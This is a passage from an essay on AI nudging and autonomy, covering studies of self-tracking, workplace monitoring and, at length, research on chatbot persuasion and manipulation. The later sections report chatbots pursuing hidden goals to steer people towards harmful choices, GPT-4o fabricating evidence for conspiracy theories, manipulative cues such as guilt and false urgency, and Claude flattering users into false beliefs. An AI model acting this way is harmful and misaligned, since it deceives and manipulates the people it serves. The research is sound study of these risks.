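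The step counts are harder to believe. Etkin analysed them as logarithms, and converting the averages back implies that students who could see their steps typically took more than twice as many as those who couldn't. Trials of adaptive prompts found no increase nearly that large. The effect on enjoyment doesn't depend on this figure, though, because students who walked further didn't enjoy walking any less.

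Etkin thinks that counting makes a pleasant activity feel like work. In the walking experiment where looking was optional, students with a working pedometer rated walking as more like work than the others did, and this statistically accounted for their lower enjoyment. In another experiment, 310 students read part of a book, and Etkin told some of them that reading was useful and educational. A page count reduced enjoyment from 5.97 to 5.19 among students who heard nothing about the purpose of reading. Among those told it was useful, the count did not detectably reduce enjoyment. Counting may therefore reduce Mara's enjoyment less than that of someone who walks purely for pleasure, because she already has a plan and a purpose.

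Even an honest reason for doing something can make it less enjoyable. In an experiment Etkin cites, preschoolers who heard that carrots would make them good at counting found the carrots less tasty and ate fewer. Version C of Mara's app tells her what walking does for her sleep. Telling her this respects her reasoning, but it might still make a pleasant walk feel like a treatment for insomnia.

*Living by the numbers* reports a more favourable result. In two online experiments with 331 people, on fitness and on reducing carbon footprints, tracking made people expect to be more motivated. People pursue both goals for the sake of a result, so the finding may be compatible with Etkin's. But expected motivation is a poor guide to actual motivation, given how wrong Etkin's participants were about walking.

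### When the prompts stop

Crowding out could leave behaviour lower after a nudge is removed than it was before the nudge, whereas people usually expect it to return to where it started. In one of Etkin's experiments, 236 adults read for eight minutes, some with a page count, and then everyone read for two more minutes without one. Those who had seen the count earlier read 3.75 pages in those two minutes, compared with 4.20 for the others. In another, 66 students could choose whether to carry on reading. Of those who had never had a page count, 48.5% wanted to continue, compared with 27.3% of those who had. The second difference amounts to only seven people, and both experiments looked at what happened within minutes, so neither can show what happens after a year with a fitness app.

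If the effect does last, a company could easily miss it. People do more while they have the count, so their activity could look healthy until they cancel the app. If they then walked less, the company might take this as proof that the app had been helping them. To find out whether it had instead weakened their own motives, researchers would need to compare former users with similar people who had never had the app. Comparing two versions of the app after switching both off wouldn't be enough, because both might have weakened those motives.

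Asking people how they feel while the prompts are still running would also help. The weekly questions planned for the ADAPT trial could detect a loss of enjoyment that step counts would not show. They could also detect a gain, since some people may need a few prompted walks to discover that they like walking.

### Monitoring at work

Employees seldom choose to be monitored, and the person reading the results may decide whether they keep their jobs. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes when their employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance, so an employer who collects data just in case may be paying for something that doesn't help. Ravid and colleagues also note that digital surveillance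 was increasing as people moved to remote work.

In 2024 the psychologists Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared how people react to being monitored by an algorithm and by a human. They ran four experiments with about 1,200 people in total, who remembered being monitored, came up with ideas while being monitored, or imagined working in a call centre. People generally felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm and criticised the surveillance more. In the two experiments where they came up with ideas, they also performed worse. In the call-centre experiment, these reactions were weaker when the monitoring was meant to help workers develop than when it was meant to evaluate them.

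This fits Deci and Ryan's distinction between feedback that informs and feedback that controls. It also gives companies a reason to describe monitoring as coaching, as Burger King did with its headsets. But people who imagine a call centre can judge only from the description. Real employees will find out whether managers use the records to help or discipline them, and a reassuring label may then lose its effect.

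### Does a prompted act have moral worth?

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but Kant thought the act had no moral worth because its motive was self-interest. Many philosophers since have held that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

A prompt can supply a motive or draw attention to one. A companion robot might look disappointed when a child refuses to share a toy. If the child shares to cheer up the robot, she resembles the shopkeeper. But the robot's expression might make her notice that her friend is upset, and she may share for her friend's sake. Similarly, if your phone reminds you that your mother has an operation today and you ring her because you are worried, the reminder affects when you call but not why.

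Someone who does whatever the machine suggests is harder to judge. Suppose the robot recommends volunteering for a literacy campaign and its owner agrees, as she would have if it had suggested golf. Her good deed depends on the robot's programming, much as the shopkeeper's honesty depends on what is profitable. She might still come to care about the people she teaches, and later sessions could have a worth that the first one lacked. Aristotle thought people became just by doing just acts, and parents tell children to say thank you long before they feel grateful.

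Whether prompts lead to better motives or replace them is partly an empirical question, and the experiments on crowding out don't answer it because they mostly measured enjoyment and persistence in activities such as colouring, reading and walking. They don't establish that a counter of good deeds would make kindness feel like work, but it would be worth finding out before building one. Moral worth also isn't the only thing that matters. The people in the literacy class learn to read whatever the volunteer's motive, and when the stakes for others are high enough, her motive may matter very little.

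### Privacy in making decisions

Being watched can change people's reasons for acting even if nobody sends them a prompt. An employer with access to location data might ask a worker why he was out at two in the morning before an important meeting. A worker who expects that question may stay home to avoid it, even though he would rather go out and doing so would harm no one.

The philosopher Marjolein Lanzing uses cases like this to argue that self-tracking apps threaten two kinds of privacy. Informational privacy is control over who can access facts about you. Decisional privacy is protection from unwanted interference in your decisions and way of life. What counts as unwanted depends on the relationship. For example, your partner may reasonably comment on how you raise your children, but your boss may not.

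Suppose an app infers that a woman is drinking too much and recommends three self-help books, three nearby doctors and some insurance policies. She can still live as she pleases, so she hasn't necessarily lost any autonomy. But Lanzing thinks the app violates her decisional privacy, because a business with something to sell has intervened in a decision about her health, where she wouldn't reasonably expect it to, and she doesn't know the reasons for the suggestions.

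Lanzing argues that the two violations reinforce each other, because each attempt to influence a decision uses personal data and produces more of it. Protecting the data wouldn't solve the whole problem, because Mara's app could keep her data perfectly secure and still move the taxi button when she was tired.

Lanzing has two answers to the objection that people buy trackers because they want advice. Users often don't know whose interests the advice serves, and they can't always refuse to use a tracker, because employers and insurers increasingly press them to. These are good answers when the company hides its aims or the user has little choice, but they are less convincing for someone who pays for a coach and understands how the company makes its money.

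Lanzing's reliance on expectations causes another problem. As more people get health advice from companies, more of them will expect it, and interference that was once a violation might stop being one without becoming any more honest or useful. To avoid this, Lanzing needs a standard for reasonable expectations that doesn't just track what people are used to.

### Desires with a history

By Frankfurt's test, people are autonomous if they now identify with the desires they act on. Smith and de Villiers-Botha, in *Hey, Google, Leave Those Kids Alone*, think it also matters how people came to have those desires. They imagine someone who grew up in an isolated cult. She may sincerely endorse its values, but she has never encountered an idea that conflicts with them, so her endorsement doesn't show that the values are her own.

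This is a historical account of autonomy, a kind that the philosopher John Christman helped develop. Smith and de Villiers-Botha divide a decision into two phases. In the exploration phase, which may last for years, people form the desires, values and emotions they later act on. In the application phase, they make the choice. For example, a child who visits an abattoir may stop wanting to eat meat, and the visit will be part of why she refuses it as an adult. Illegitimate interference in either phase can make a decision less autonomous.

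On this view, one guilt message interferes with Mara's decision on one Thursday. A year of such messages might leave her ashamed of taking taxis, and that shame would affect her decisions long after she deleted the app. If she then said she approved of walking, that would prove little, because the messages might have produced the approval too.

Everyone's desires have outside causes, so the account can't require people to form their desires without influence. Smith and de Villiers-Botha ask only that people be relatively free from interference. They accept interference that protects others or benefits the person, if it comes from someone who has a mandate and can be held accountable. Parents, unlike a toy company, have such a mandate over their children.

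These conditions are sensible, but they mean that a desire's history alone doesn't settle the matter. A parent and a toy company could use the same methods to give a child the same love of dolls, and under the account, only the company's influence might be objectionable. The objection would then concern who has the right to shape a child, not whether the child's desire is her own.

### Why children are the hardest case

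Children spend much of their time in what Smith and de Villiers-Botha call the exploration phase. An adult who gets a misleading message can compare it with values she already has, but a child may be forming her values from such messages. Harm can affect a child both when it happens and later, through her development, and she is less able to foresee or escape it. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* gives the example of a girl whose feed keeps recommending influencers with a stereotyped idea of femininity. She may not recognise the stereotype, and may conclude that she ought to be like them.

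Hello Barbie, a talking doll introduced in 2015 and since discontinued, shows how a product can combine watching with steering. In one game, the doll asked children which shop in an imaginary town their relatives would like to run. If a child said her father would choose the pet shop, the doll asked which animals he liked best. According to Smith and de Villiers-Botha, the company used such answers to strengthen the child's bond with the doll, learn more about her family and encourage her to want more Barbie products. A child could hardly have weighed up that exchange, since to her it was a game with a friend.

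Smith and de Villiers-Botha conclude that most hypernudging of children should be illegal. They would allow it only where the benefit is clear and outweighs the possible loss of autonomy, and where whoever does it has a mandate to look after the child. They apply this even to a company whose platform detects signs of depression in a teenager. Encouraging her to talk to her parents would be in her interest, but they think a private company shouldn't do it on its own authority. They leave open whether the company should have to tell someone who does have that authority. If it doesn't have to, their rule could leave a child in danger without help from the only party that had noticed.

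Smith and de Villiers-Botha's evidence for lasting effects is weaker than their argument. One of their main examples is a campaign that Cambridge Analytica ran during the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, using music, dances and videos to make voting unpopular with young people. They acknowledge that its effectiveness is hard to determine, and it targeted only one election. To learn what constant steering does to character, researchers would have to follow children into adulthood and compare them with others who had grown up with much less of it. By the time the results came in, the children in the study would already have formed many of their values.

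## Is influence through conversation any safer?

Hello Barbie steered children by talking with them. For adults, conversation seems to have an advantage over a taxi button that moves, because a chatbot has to offer reasons, which they can question or reject. If the reasons are honest, this is rational persuasion, which respects autonomy. But an AI that engages people's reasoning can also give them false beliefs.

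### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The most hopeful evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against each person's particular belief. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. It appeared even in people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched, and it spread to conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

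The experiments suggest that many people who believe conspiracy theories had never come across good enough evidence against their own version. This challenges influential theories that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence because they meet psychological needs. If the experiments are right, the AI changed people's minds by giving them reasons, as a well-informed and patient friend might.

The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers about possible problems. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently. The researchers say that a reanalysis upholds their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released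 corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20%.

Follow-up experiments also support the result. *Just the facts* describes one in which 1,297 people had debunking conversations that differed in eight ways, and the effect held under most of the changes. ScienceUpFirst summarises another, with nearly 1,000 people, in which the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human. This suggests that the arguments persuaded people, rather than any special trust in machines.

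### Talking people into them

A chatbot that can correct false beliefs might spread them just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after a chatbot argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief in three of the experiments, and how many of the chatbot's checkable claims were false when it argued for the theory.

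| Chatbot | Change when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. Nearly all the theories were false. One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the chatbot presented made-up evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

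People also preferred the chatbot that was misleading them. They rated its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and said it gave them more new information. The researchers suggest this is partly because people had picked theories they found somewhat credible, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them while the other one agreed.

Debunking did have some advantages over promotion. It moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. It also greatly improved the posts people wrote for an imaginary social media account, whereas promotion had little effect on them. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start, and the belief of the participant worried about aircraft dropped to 10%. But the researchers had told these people that the chatbot had misled them, which a real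 propagandist wouldn't do.

A simple instruction to be accurate cut the chatbot's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its power to debunk them roughly unchanged. A newer model, GPT-5.2, refused almost every request to promote one. Safeguards can therefore favour the truth, at least if the company running the model wants them to.

The instruction didn't remove the whole effect, possibly because a chatbot can mislead people by telling them some true facts and leaving out others. If Mara's app used a chatbot to persuade her to walk, the chatbot could tell her accurately how well she sleeps after walking and never ask about her sore knee. Checking each claim wouldn't reveal the omission.

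### More facts, fewer of them true

Most persuasion concerns questions less clear-cut than whether a conspiracy theory is true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models, whose task was to persuade them to take a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

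Personalisation mattered much less than many people fear. Telling the model about the person, such as their existing opinion and reasons for it, added only 0.43 percentage points on average. But in the Fitbit trial of exercise nudges, personalisation seemed to account for most of the benefit. A walking prompt has to arrive when someone can act on it, whereas a good argument about housing policy may persuade almost anyone.

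Psychological tactics didn't help much either. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including one for moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values). Moral reframing did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence, which was 27% more persuasive than that basic instruction. Across all the experiments, differences in the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the conversations were.

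How companies trained their models could matter more than the models' size. Two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers assumed were equally large differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, more than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also tested a cheap way to make a model more persuasive. At each turn the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger version of GPT-4o. Like the algorithm that chose Mara's guilt message, this method selects messages for their predicted effect on the person, whether or not they are true.

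The models' claims tended to become less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and their accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 claims each, nearly 30% of which were inaccurate.

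False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of claims may run out of true ones.

This looks inconsistent with the conspiracy experiments, in which a ban on falsehoods removed most of the effect. The topics probably explain the difference. Political issues usually have real arguments on both sides, so a model can argue for either without lying, but few true facts support a false conspiracy theory.

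Even if every claim were accurate, their number would be a problem for autonomy. Rational persuasion requires that people can assess the reasons they hear, and hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a short chat. Someone who gives in because the chatbot seems to know so much is deferring to it, even if the conversation feels like an exchange of arguments.

Outside an experiment, people may not want to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, but the payment didn't depend on staying beyond the second exchange, and people stayed for seven exchanges on average.

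### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

A study that measures only changes of opinion can't distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure process harm and outcome harm separately in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

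To measure process harm, the researchers looked for manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics in a message. There were eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people as outsiders, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Another language model counted the cues, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.

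To measure outcomes, they recorded people's beliefs before and after the conversation and then gave them chances to act. The experiments covered three subjects:

- **Public policy.** The model argued for or against a national policy. People could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment to a campaign group.
- **Finance.** People divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask for a meeting with a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
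- **Health.** People chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but participants didn't learn this until the end, so they thought they were making real commitments.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first talked to a model with a covert goal, such as getting them to prefer the risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative cues. The second talked to a model that also had a covert goal but had no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers had told it not to deceive people or make up information. The control group read a set of cards instead.

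The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. The model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had a covert goal but no instruction to use them. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning others.

Rates per reply also understate how often people encounter these tactics, because every conversation had at least five exchanges. If each reply were equally and independently likely to contain a cue, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one 84% of the time with the instructions and 37% of the time without them. The real figures may be lower, since cues probably cluster in some conversations.

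The table shows how the two versions of the model compared with the cards, and with each other where they differed.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became more confident in a view they already leaned towards | Both did better than the cards | Both did better than the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | The version with only a covert goal did worse than the cards |
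| Switched sides | Both did better than the cards | Both did better than the cards | The version told to manipulate did better than the cards and the other version |
| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | Both did better than the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both did better than the cards | No clear difference |

In most of these comparisons, telling the model to manipulate people had no detectable effect on how much it influenced them. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when told to manipulate, but its influence did not measurably increase. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that chatbots persuade mainly by giving people information.

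People changed their minds less in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more in those where it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, so the appeals to guilt or fear may have backfired, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Guilt could still get Mara to walk home, as her algorithm predicts, since the experiments didn't test short messages that arrive when someone is tired.

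The cues can still be a process harm even though they added so little. But a company can't use the number of cues to predict how much a model will influence people. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both process and outcome harms.

The study also doesn't compare manipulation with honest persuasion. Both versions of the model hid a goal, so on Susser and colleagues' definition both may have been manipulating people, even in the 91% of replies that contained none of the eight cues. The two versions may have done about equally well because hiding the goal and choosing facts to suit it accounted for most of their influence. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group that talked to a model that announced its goal, or to one that had no goal and gave both sides.

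The control group's cards were one-sided too, so the study measures what a conversation adds to biased reading. It can't show how much the model would change people's minds compared with leaving them alone or giving them balanced information. The results also depend on how persuasive the cards were. The model did worst in the health experiments, but the cards there, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective. The model may also have been less persuasive about health, since people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject.

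The results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the health and policy experiments, but less likely to become more confident in their views. A company that tests a chatbot only on Americans may learn little about its effects elsewhere.

### What a hidden goal does

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment, but it gives a better idea of the effect of a hidden goal because all 233 participants talked to a chatbot. Some got advice on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others on emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had four possible answers, and the researchers considered one best and the other three harmful. One harmful product, for example, was cheap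 at first but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget.

People rated a set of answers before and after a conversation with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version had the goal of helping them. Another had the hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful answer. The third had the same hidden goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| | Tried to help | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
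|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful answer (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful answer (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best answer (purchases) | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the best answer (emotional problems) | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the chatbot helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the chatbot helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

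The paper's abstract gives different purchase figures, including 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the version that tried to help, but the gap is large either way.

The hidden goal had a big effect, and the list of tactics added almost nothing. As in the DeepMind experiments, the chatbot didn't need instructions on how to manipulate people. The tactics may have made people more suspicious, though. In their comments on the purchases, 28.9% of those who talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the version with only a hidden goal. Even so, most people found both versions helpful.

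These people were easier to steer than most shoppers would be, because they were choosing for an imaginary user, from products without brand names that they couldn't look up, and with no money at stake. Even the version meant to help left more than a quarter of people with a worse choice than they had started with. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden goal changes what people choose, but the percentages may not carry over to real purchases.

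### Moral judgements and questions

A Socratic assistant would discuss people's moral views with them, which seems riskier than advising on a fitness tracker. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change such views in five minutes. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong judged eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly, on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each of four judgements, they discussed the situation with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their rating. After each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

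The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although that result comes from only 26 people. Average ratings barely changed for situations people hadn't discussed. The chatbot had less effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer.

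An obvious weakness of the design is that regression to the mean could look like persuasion, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. When people rate something again, unusually high ratings tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if nobody tries to influence them.

Teng and colleagues say that they ruled this out. They divided the ratings of the undiscussed situations into high and low ones, and neither group changed significantly over the five minutes. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect but less well for the lasting one, because the high ratings of undiscussed situations had also fallen after two weeks. Some of the later drop would therefore probably have happened without the chatbot, so their claim that its influence grew stronger over time is doubtful.

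Alternatively, any discussion of a moral problem might make people's judgements more moderate. The cats-and-dogs conversations can't rule this out, because they gave people no reason to think further about the situation. A better test would compare the chatbot with a balanced discussion of the same situation, and have the chatbot push some ratings away from the middle.

The chatbot's instructions may matter more than the size of its effect. Its instructions were to sound neutral, raise moral considerations through questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing. Users would find it hard to tell this chatbot from a Socratic assistant. Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the influence, because they rated both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like a chatbot and still suspect it of steering them. But if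 the immediate effect is real, asking questions doesn't by itself prevent an AI from steering people, as Koralus's example of the food delivery app suggested.

An AI may also influence people's opinions while it helps them write. Teng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and others, in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Warnings had a similarly limited effect in the experiments on defaults. People who accept a biased suggestion may feel that the argument is their own because it appears in their essay.

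### Flattery and deference in real use

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot a position to argue for. Everyday conversations with an AI seldom start that way, and the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues shows what can go wrong even so. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the rates of severe cases in its own summary:

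- **False beliefs:** about 1 conversation in 1,300. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them.
- **Value judgements that aren't the user's own:** about 1 in 2,100. Here users rely on Claude to tell them what is right and wrong.
- **Actions that go against the user's values:** about 1 in 6,000. Here users hand over many of their decisions.

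Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of risk. The severe rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

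When Claude risked giving people false beliefs, it was most often by flattering them. Users described a suspicion about a partner or a plot against them, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer. Claude seldom invented facts, unlike the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories. This flattery distorts people's beliefs without bypassing their deliberation.

Anthropic stresses that these users weren't passive victims of manipulation. They asked questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", usually accepted the answers, and gave up their autonomy voluntarily. Claude wasn't pursuing a hidden goal in these conversations, but someone who asks for reassurance in a crisis may find it hard to judge the reply. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and these conversations were more likely to involve the other risks.

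These figures measure risk, and the researchers found evidence of actual harm less often. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time and many people wouldn't come back to say they regretted what they did.

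One version of Claude rated conversations with other versions, and its ratings were within one level of a human's on the four-level scale more than 95% of the time, which helps answer the concern that this method is circular. The bigger limitation is that nobody followed up with the users, so the study can't show whether they would have sent an angry message or believed in a plot without Claude's help.

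In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the rise came from a change in Claude's behaviour, in who used it or in who chose to give ratings.

Users generally rated the risky conversations above average. Approval fell below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, partly because many had come to regret it. When they seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it. Companies that train models on user feedback can therefore expect it to discourage some of the advice that people regret, but not responses that leave people with beliefs they never learn are false.

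## Who sets the goal, what people are told and what the law forbids

User ratings are a weak safeguard against manipulation. People might be safer if they chose the system's goal themselves, if they got a warning when it tried to influence them, or if the law forbade the worst methods.

### Three owners of the same app

What Mara's app does when it infers that she is tired depends on who set its goal.

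If Mara set the goal, the app tries to get her to walk because she asked it to. She can change the goal whenever she likes.

Mara's employer might supply the same app in a health programme, with a target of 8,000 steps a day, hoping that fitter staff will take less sick leave. She may agree and may even want to walk more. But if her manager can see who refused, her agreement is weak evidence of what she wants. The target also leaves out things that matter to her, such as getting home in time to see a friend.

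An advertiser might want Mara to break her plan. A taxi firm, for example, could pay for its button to appear on the first screen, with a discount, on the evenings when she is tired. The inference that helped her keep her plan would then help the firm get her to break it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a similar example of manipulation, in which an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

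Choosing her own goal protects Mara from serving someone else's interests, but it doesn't make every method acceptable. The guilt message shames her even if walking was her idea. An employer's app, by contrast, could send a respectful message asking whether tonight is an exception.

### What a general consent leaves out

Self-nudging gives Mara control of the method as well as the goal. If she decides on Sunday that the app should hide the taxi button after short nights, she already knows on Thursday what the app will do, when and why.

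Accepting "personalised encouragement" in the terms of service is very different. Suppose Mara accepts it in January, and in March the algorithm starts using guilt because it gets tired people walking. In January nobody, including the company, knew it would do this, so at most Mara agreed to let the app experiment on her.

Yeung made a similar objection to Facebook's experiment on users' moods. Facebook's researchers planned that experiment and could have described it to users beforehand, whereas a learning system may change its tactics every week without anyone at the company noticing.

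The company could ask Mara to approve only particular kinds of message, ask again before the system tried another kind, and let her permission lapse after three months. The requests would have to come at a fixed time, such as Sunday morning, because an algorithm rewarded for steps could otherwise learn to send them when she was most likely to say yes. It would also be better to ask her after a few weeks without messages, since the messages themselves might have led her to approve.

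Self-nudging has its own problem, which is that Mara may disagree on Thursday with what she decided on Sunday. If she can cancel the rule with one tap, it may not help her much. If she can't cancel it, she'll be bound by a decision she made before she hurt her knee. One compromise is to let her order a taxi at any time but make changes to the rule take effect the next day. She could then always get home, and being tired one evening wouldn't be enough to undo her plan.

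### Warnings during a conversation

Warning people about a default removed only part of its effect, and people who had been told that a writing assistant was biased still moved towards its opinions. Those warnings did not explain how the influence worked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that points out manipulative tactics as a chatbot uses them.

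In the experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful goal, such as pushing people towards risky financial decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether the reply applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who clicked on the reply could see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

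Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with DISARM moved 3.3. The DISARM group also thought the chatbot less ethical and its advice more biased. The tool reduced their intention to follow the advice, but by less than it reduced their trust in the chatbot's intentions.

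Even with the tags on screen, people confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and about 40% of messages showed no resistance. People who went along with the chatbot more often also tended to change their beliefs more, but this is only a correlation.

DISARM worked as well as it did partly because it had information no ordinary user would have. The researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the tool read that choice. When two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Smith and colleagues therefore consider reliable detection an unsolved problem.

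Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody knows whether false alarms from the tool would make people distrust honest advice. No group got the opening warning without the tags, so the warning alone may have caused much of the tool's effect.

A company has some of the information that an outside detector lacks. Under the guilt message, Mara's app could print, "We sent this because you slept badly. The system earns a point if you walk." The algorithm may have no record that the message works through guilt, but the company knows what it rewards and which data determined the timing. Mara would learn more from this note than from a label saying that an AI wrote the message. Judging by the debunking experiments, such a label does little to weaken persuasion. The European Commission also accepts that a chatbot can deceive people despite a notice that it is an AI.

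### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a), the main provision on manipulation, applies to anyone who markets or uses a system that meets all four of its further conditions. The European Commission explains each condition in its guidelines, and Version B of Mara's app, which sends her a guilt message at her weakest moment, is a useful test case.

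- **Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Purposefully manipulative ones typically exploit a bias, a psychological weakness or a situation that makes someone easier to influence. Sending guilt to a tired person fits this description. The ban can apply even if the system learned the technique in training and nobody intended it.
- **Material distortion of behaviour.** The technique must aim to change people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. In the invented figures for Mara's app, guilt got her to walk on ten more tired evenings in a hundred than the facts did, and a regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether that is substantial.
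- **Impaired informed decision.** The technique must make people appreciably less able to decide on the basis of relevant information, including how the system may affect them. Mara knows that she can take a taxi and what it costs, but not that the app waited for a bad night. Regulators usually consider the average person in the group affected, but they can consider one individual when the manipulation is highly personalised.
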